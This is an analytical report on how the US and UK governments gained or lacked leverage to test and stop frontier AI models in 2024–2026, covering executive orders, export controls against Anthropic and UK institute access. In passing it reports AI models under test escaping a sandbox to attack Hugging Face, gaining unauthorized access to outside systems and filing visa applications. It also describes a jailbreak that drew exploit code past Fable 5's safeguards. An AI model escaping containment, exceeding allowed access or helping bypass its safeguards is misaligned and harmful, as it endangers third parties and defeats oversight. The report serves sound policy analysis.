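Between 2024 and 2026 the government got better access to more companies' models but lost the only kind of information that a company could not withhold. Developers may also have more to lose by leaving the agreements than they did in 2024, though that is a generous reading of what Microsoft and NIST have described. A developer that left would lose access to government specialists and classified tests, but CAISI would lose early access to the developer's model, which it could not get anywhere else.

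Wider coverage arguably reduces dependence anyway. If the leading developers' models have similar abilities, a government that has tested four of them can make a good guess about a fifth whose developer refuses access. Testers who have examined several models can also tell more easily whether a result is unusual.

Inferring a model's abilities from tests of its rivals works best for ordinary models, but officials worry most about exceptional ones. In the spring of 2026, they were alarmed by the unusual hacking abilities of a single model, Mythos. Tests of its rivals might have shown roughly where the field was heading, but they couldn't have established what Mythos could do. A model well ahead of the others would be the hardest to assess this way, and its developer might also have the most commercial reason to keep outsiders away from it.

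More agreements also mean more work for a small office. Gold reported that CAISI had about 30 staff, a budget of less than $15 million a year and no permanent director, while the UK institute had three times as many staff. With five developers releasing models every few months, CAISI could easily get early access to more models than its staff can test. It can also choose to test Chinese open-weight models, as it has done without needing an agreement, but this leaves less staff time for models from the companies that have signed.

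Agreements with many developers could still give the government some leverage, because refusing would be more embarrassing for a company whose main rivals had all agreed to testing. Meta, for example, joined the talks at Bletchley but isn't named in NIST's announcements of August 2024 or May 2026. But that pressure depends on publicity. The public learned about xAI's agreement from a podcast, and the government took down its announcement of the newest agreements within days. If a developer quietly stopped supplying its models, people outside the government might not find out.

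## Did the 2026 executive order make US testing compulsory?

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a formal process for the federal government to review powerful AI models before release, but developers could decline to take part. The order came a month after CAISI's newest testing agreements and dealt mainly with models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

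### What the order asks of developers

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which contains most of what matters to developers, gave three agencies 60 days to prepare a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

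The benchmark is a set of tests of a model's hacking ability. The agencies also set a threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Both the tests and the threshold are classified. This makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but a company also can't work out from public documents whether its next model will be covered, so it has to ask.

The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting CISA, the Pentagon and the White House's cyber and science advisers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this leaves the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The decision doesn't oblige the developer to do anything. The director also probably couldn't make that decision about an unreleased closed model without the developer's help, because testing the model requires running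 it.

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, could get the model well before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would be within its terms.

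Section 3 of the order states that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, concludes that the government cannot veto a launch and that developers still control their release dates.

That clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, so it does not promise that the government will never block a model. Section 5 preserves any powers that agencies already have under other laws. The administration used one of those powers the same month, when it effectively took two Anthropic models off the market through export controls (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

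### The draft that Trump did not sign

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), that draft called on developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release and to give operators of critical infrastructure early access. Lawfare reported that the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", and CyberScoop reported that he was worried about competition with China.

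Politico reported that Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had opposed the draft, and that OpenAI had supported it. If so, industry figures helped to weaken a process meant to check their own companies' models. The draft was voluntary too, so they didn't defeat a legal duty. The main change was to reduce the time requested from three months to one. That mattered to companies that intended to cooperate, because three months is a long time to hold back a product when rivals release new models every few months.

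The longer period also posed a problem for other governments. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a company that gave the US government a model for 90 days could share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. The shorter period reduced the problem, but in August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The UK institute's early access could therefore come to depend on Washington as well as on the developer.

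### A framework known mostly from memory

On 3 August the White House said that it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but wouldn't reveal its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Trump's order made the benchmark classified, but not the framework. A White House official said that the framework being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

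The next day, officials presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* later reported that officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies in the room were largely relying on memory. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials also told the companies they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

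Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from people briefed on the meetings, whom Axios quoted in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said a covered model is a closed model that has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean".

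Officials encouraged companies to submit models in nearly their final form. This should avoid the trouble the institutes had with the early version of o1, but it gives developers less time to fix anything the testers find. The accounts of the framework don't mention versions without safeguards, which CAISI was already getting "frequently" under its own agreements.

Submitted models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets this as requiring developers to restrict their own staff's use of the models. That would be a big concession, because companies use unreleased models in their own work and most proposals for oversight have not covered such use. But the phrase could also refer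 to government employees. In either case, the restriction would apply only to models that developers chose to submit.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly doesn't restrict them after release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) suggests the likely aim was to help American companies compete with Chinese ones. An early review arguably matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them. But a voluntary American process was always unlikely to reach Chinese developers, and an industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Meta and Nvidia, which also develop open models, are easier for Washington to reach. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that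 officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

### Complaints from outside the room

Smaller developers had two main complaints. Companies that officials hadn't invited didn't know what they were expected to do under the framework, and Semafor reported concerns that they might decline a government review because they knew too little about it. Companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model at all. Nolan reported that some of them feared customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", which would give the largest developers a commercial advantage.

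The second complaint suggests one way a voluntary review could become hard to refuse. If banks and hospitals bought only models that the government had reviewed, a developer would need the review to sell to them, even though no law required it. But the secrecy weakens this pressure, because customers can't easily insist on a review when they don't know which models have had one.

Under the order, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, nevertheless called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That is wrong as a description of the order, but it may be closer to how companies experience it. A developer that doesn't know the terms, and has seen the government pull a competitor's models, might well treat a request as an instruction. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made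 the opposite objection, that "secret, voluntary rules" were inadequate for such an important technology.

In September Axios reported that the final framework also had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models. On 21 July OpenAI had confirmed such an incident, in which its software escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three more, in which models under test had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Companies still didn't know how to start a review or which officials would see their models.

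### From CAISI to the security agencies

The order gave CAISI no role by name. Its parent agency, NIST, appeared only as part of the Commerce Department, which the three lead agencies had to consult. The White House had been moving in this direction for some time. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in early May that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had just left as CAISI's director after four days, reportedly under pressure, and Chris Fall had replaced him.

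On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. The officials included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's summary. Some people in the administration believed the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

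In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its reports where possible. He argued that the reports helped outside researchers and that CAISI had used them to warn businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The halt either wasn't total or didn't last. In late November, NIST's page for the center listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal* article. This is weak evidence about American models, though, because CAISI didn't have to protect any American company's secrets in the report.

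The halt had little effect on what the government itself could learn, but without public reports, developers had less reason to worry about their models doing badly in tests.

The NSA has an advantage as a tester because it knows more about hacking than CAISI does, but it isn't a neutral examiner. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum signed three days after the order directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The agencies that review a model for dangerous hacking abilities may therefore want to use those abilities themselves. CISA was also poorly equipped to help, because the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

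Moving testing to more powerful agencies didn't make it compulsory. The NSA has legal powers to gather foreign intelligence, but the order gave it no new power to demand a model from an American company.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order, and AI companies' chief executives signed an accord with the White House. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

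Days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the task force's job included carrying out the accord with six leading developers, and Clayton might let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. One of its aims was to prevent overregulation, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

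In October, however, the force surprisingly issued what sounded like an order. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Clayton and the force's three other leaders, Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, warned all AI companies that late notification, inadequate fixes and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

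The warning, as Stan reports it, cites no statute and specifies no penalty. There was no obvious federal statute to cite. Axios had reported the month before that Congress had passed no law defining an AI incident or how companies should report one. Some states had passed laws, but these didn't cover an event like the Hugging Face attack.

Michael, a defense undersecretary, still had to build the reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A company that wanted to comply in October would have had to guess what counted as an incident and how quickly to report it.

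The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. If the period began that day, it ends on 12 February 2027. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, they didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

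In mid-November the force apparently changed its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that, at a closed meeting, the force urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months so that companies would voluntarily report serious security incidents. Officials thought the existing standards for regulatory action discouraged companies from sharing information. Michael was still working with companies on a standard way to report incidents. Emergent is a software company with a news page, so its account needs some caution, although it is detailed and cites an administration official.

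Companies' fear of liability was a problem. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned that legal protections for voluntarily sharing information about software vulnerabilities would expire on 30 September unless Congress acted.

### Can a duty be compulsory without a law?

A legal duty to report normally specifies what a company must report, to whom and by when, and what happens if it doesn't. Biden's reporting requirement met much of this standard because it named a statute, the information due and the models covered, whereas the October demand specified none of these things.

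If a developer discovered that one of its unreleased models had broken into another company's network and kept quiet about it, the government might never find out. If it did, prosecutors could consider computer crime charges, and the Federal Trade Commission, which Ferguson chairs, could investigate whether the developer had misled its customers. But they would be enforcing laws against hacking and deception, since no federal law makes it an offense to ignore the Super Intelligence Force.

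The best argument for calling the demand compulsory is that companies have learned to fear this administration. In June it used export controls against Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had designated the company a supply chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Even without a statute, a developer's lawyers could conclude that ignoring the demand might harm the company. Someone familiar with the discussions over the August framework told Axios that it relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and incident reporting probably relies on the same motive.

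That is real pressure, but it differs from a duty in ways that matter for dependence. A company can't know what will happen if it refuses, so one that thinks itself too important to punish may take the risk. Officials can also drop the demand as easily as they made it. If Emergent's account is right, they largely dropped it within about a month, by offering relief from liability in exchange for reports they had just told companies to provide. They would have had less need to offer that relief if they could have compelled the reports.

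It is less clear why the developers cooperated. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google said it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Both companies may have feared being treated as Anthropic had been, or they may have wanted the government's help and approval. Neither case shows what would have happened if the company had refused.

The order and the October demand changed the government's position only slightly on the four measures. The access score still falls to 0 if a developer refuses. Because no statute backs the demand, the information score remains 1 if a developer cooperates and 0 if it doesn't.

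Sanctions for refusing a test could reasonably be rated at step 1, up from 0. The order sets no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or becoming trusted partners. This matters much more to a developer that sells to the government than to one that doesn't. Exit stays at step 1 because a developer that left would lose some government business and help, but the government would still lose more.

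Some members of Congress evidently didn't consider the review compulsory. Senator Mark Warner's bill would replace the order's voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties.

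## Can the US government stop a model without the developer's consent?

The US government stopped two models without their developer's consent on 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order that kept early government review voluntary. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before letting any foreign national use its two newest models. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, and the one it sold to the public stayed off until 1 July.

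### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5, the public version, had heavy safeguards. When a classifier flagged a request as possible hacking, another model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its invitation-only program for defensive cybersecurity. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the program (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

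The US government had examined Fable 5 before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK institute, private organizations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release. If this one anonymous account is right, the government stopped a model it had cleared only days earlier, though no law required that approval.

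In between, officials learned of a report from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to apply for a license before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply.

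This was an is-informed letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sends these letters to tell a company confidentially that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction (see Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Most export rules apply to everyone who deals in a listed item, but an is-informed letter applies only to the company that receives it. The license requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific buyers.

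The government's internal process was also quick. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the rules didn't require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments would have reviewed a license application from Anthropic, but they didn't have to approve the letter requiring a license.

Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. Under the "deemed export" principle, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country, so Anthropic couldn't comply just by blocking connections from abroad. The order covered a Canadian programmer on a temporary visa in Seattle, for example, and Anthropic's foreign staff unless they were permanent residents. The company had no reliable way to check nationality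 in real time, and mistakes could lead to prosecution. A developer that already checked its customers' passports might have been able to keep serving Americans.

### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. This was the government's formal reason, but he didn't explain how they might use them. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares his account with Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something that worked as a cyber weapon. He said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

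Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the same material and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It also argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

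These test results come from the company with the most to gain from them, but they are specific, and an outsider with the Amazon report could check them. The government published no evidence of its own, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking it to lift the restrictions. Even if officials thought these particular flaws were minor, they might reasonably have worried that a trick that worked on easy targets would soon work on harder ones. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that opened up a wide range of hacking abilities.

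It is less clear whether Anthropic refused an earlier request. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026) asking when officials had first raised the problem and whether they had given the company a chance to fix it. They also asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

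### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides talked almost daily. Both wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Rozenshtein thought that a long ban on a leading model could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 government-approved organizations, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use the model too. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable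 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first.

Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic wrote on the day of the withdrawal that CAISI's researchers had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CyberScoop also reported that CAISI had stress-tested the new classifiers. Anthropic, the company being tested, made CAISI's opinion public at a time when officials had told the center to pause its own public reports.

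CAISI may also have contributed to the original decision. When a House member asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that such assessments were the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the department. He didn't claim that CAISI had recommended the order. If its researchers thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, their work is unlikely to have been the main reason for the order.

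CAISI's technical work had become part of a coercive decision. Anthropic couldn't sell its product, so it had a strong reason to want a good result from the government's testers, as a drug company does when it is waiting for a license.

Besides a better classifier, the settlement gave the government several promises from Anthropic. Designated officials would get expanded early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. Anthropic would also assign staff to work alongside government testers, provide computing power for their research and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Lutnick, in his final letter, reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". The promises were not legal duties, and Anthropic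 said that some of them reflected work it was already doing. But the company now risked a specific penalty for breaking them, and NIST's descriptions of the testing agreements include no such penalty.

### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that provision. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

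Lawyers disagree mainly about whether using a model over the internet involves an export at all. Fable 5's users receive its answers but never its weights. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely wasn't an export as long as the companies transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau authority over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked that authority.

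The department has two possible replies. The first is that access can amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of it. The argument is weak, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay. Engineers can reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs, so the possibility of a laborious copy has not usually been enough for the rule to apply.

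Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This argument would support restricting certain kinds of answer, but it is less convincing as a reason to block an entire model, including its help with spreadsheets and essays. Lutnick's letter didn't single out any kind of answer. Rozenshtein considers the department's legal theory plausible overall, but thinks a blanket ban would depend on showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

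The order's geographical scope was another weakness. The military intelligence regulation applies to specific countries, including China and Russia, while the order also covered users in Canada and Britain. The regulations also exempt software already available to the public, which might have helped Anthropic, since Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. If that argument is right, the department would have a stronger legal case by acting before a launch.

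No court resolved any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department's power has therefore worked once, but a judge might later take it away. The order lasted 18 days, and few federal lawsuits end that quickly, so even a good legal argument may not be much help to a developer that is losing sales every day.

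### Requests to OpenAI and approval of partners

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos.

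OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access one customer at a time. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this established a practice of government approval for new models. It cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

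OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and no published order required it. The company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. But Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. He told staff that limiting the launch was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach. So the government had some leverage over OpenAI, though it's less certain that the company limited the launch because it expected a penalty. The government had just penalized its closest rival, but there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI.

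Even some of the president's allies were uneasy. Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic, but he later warned that restricting access to American models could undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

In July, CNBC reported that the government would take over decisions about who could use the most capable models before their general release. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarizes the report, which relied on two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic would need government approval for its list of Glasswing partners, and OpenAI for Daybreak, a similar program. The approvals would run through Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government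 doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies' participation was "voluntary".

The official's statement is hard to reconcile with the events of June. Lutnick's letter of 26 June listed the organizations that could have Mythos 5, and all others still needed a license. Semafor had also reported that officials objected to one of Anthropic's earlier partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, because of its links to China. The official may have meant only that no standing rule required approval. That was true of Anthropic after 30 June, because Lutnick had withdrawn the license requirement that gave his list legal force. Yet in its post that day, the company said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

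CNBC's account of Gold Eagle relies on anonymous sources and describes what officials intended. It doesn't show how many partner lists they later approved, or whether they ever turned a company down.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

The Defense Department had already tried to change Anthropic's behavior in a different way. Anthropic's contracts for national security work prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's summary of the court's opinion, reports that on 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic refused. According to the summary, Hegseth determined on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems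 was a significant supply-chain risk, and officials then ordered its removal within 180 days.

This measure went beyond an ordinary customer's power to stop buying, because it also kept military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Hegseth separately ordered contractors not to do any business with Anthropic, and Trump announced a ban across the whole government. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

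Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the other designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported.

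The Washington court reached nearly the opposite conclusion on 25 September, upholding the designation by two votes to one and rejecting the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant the request.

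The designation was costly, but by the autumn it hadn't made Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms, and the company was still in court. The export order got results within hours because it cut off all of the product's customers, while the designation cut off only one group of them. The Pentagon dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about testing. It bears on testing only indirectly, as a warning of what the administration might do to a company that refuses it something.

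### What a license requirement can't get

If a developer finished a model and refused to share it with the government, Lutnick or a successor could send the company an is-informed letter before the launch. The company would then have to cancel the launch or break the law, unless it could verify its users' nationality. This puts sanctions at step 3 on the scale, a ban on release, while the voluntary framework alone could justify only step 1. The step 3 score depends on a legal theory that no court has tested.

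Access and information stay at 0 because the letter to Anthropic didn't entitle anyone to run tests, see a version without safeguards or read internal records. A developer that was eager to sell abroad would probably hand over what officials asked for, and Anthropic's promises at the end of June suggest what such a deal might look like. But a developer that preferred to keep its model to itself wouldn't have to give the government anything, and could still use the model for its own research as long as it kept foreign staff away from it. That restriction would hurt the developer, since AI companies rely heavily on foreign researchers.

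The government also has to know about a model before it can stop it. In June it acted on a report by Amazon researchers about a public Anthropic product. They couldn't have written one about a model that Anthropic had kept secret. A letter would also do little about an open-weight model after its release, or about a Chinese developer that doesn't need an American license.

Exit moves to about step 2 because the shutdown hurt both sides. Anthropic lost its newest product while it was preparing to sell shares. American companies and agencies lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

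CAISI had none of this power. Lutnick signed the letters under laws that the Bureau of Industry and Security administers, and he could have decided without asking CAISI to test anything. The center may still benefit from the power. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler cited no law that would allow this, but said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out of the voluntary process.

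## Did UK testing ever rest on more than consent?

The British government had no equivalent of the Commerce Department's letters. Between 2024 and 2026 its institute got access to more models, and in more revealing forms, but every developer that supplied one could have refused. In September 2026 even a developer's consent was not always enough, because the White House asked two American companies to keep new models from British testers.

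### A slow start

In the spring of 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico cited four people close to the matter in reporting that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and that neither had let the UK institute test them first. Anthropic had released its latest models in March, also without testing by the institute. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company was working with the institute on how governments might do such testing, which he called "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

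Clark's objection was practical and could be resolved with time. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, raised a harder one. He told Politico that AI companies couldn't keep "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. That institute had barely started work and didn't sign its first formal testing agreements until August. But most of the developers Britain wanted to examine were American, so they had an obvious reason to put their own government first.

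The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, gave a more positive account that spring. It reported "real engagement" from the leading companies and said it had already tested one frontier model before its release, but named neither the model nor the developer. Both accounts may be right, since Politico's list of holdouts didn't include Google DeepMind, the third company that had promised early access in June 2023. The tested model may have been one of Google's.

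### How access grew

Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and the joint tests with the American institute followed in the autumn. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute said it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. Some of those were already public when it tested them, including models in an April 2024 round of tests, so the number it tested before release must be lower.

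Outsiders can check little of this work. AISI explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies. In *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, Raconteur counted only two detailed public evaluations and described anonymous results for 22 models, all of which were vulnerable to jailbreaks. AISI identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviors in 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards and perform illicit tasks.

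Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to cooperate. It also weakens bad publicity as a penalty, because customers can't hold a poor result against a developer they can't identify.

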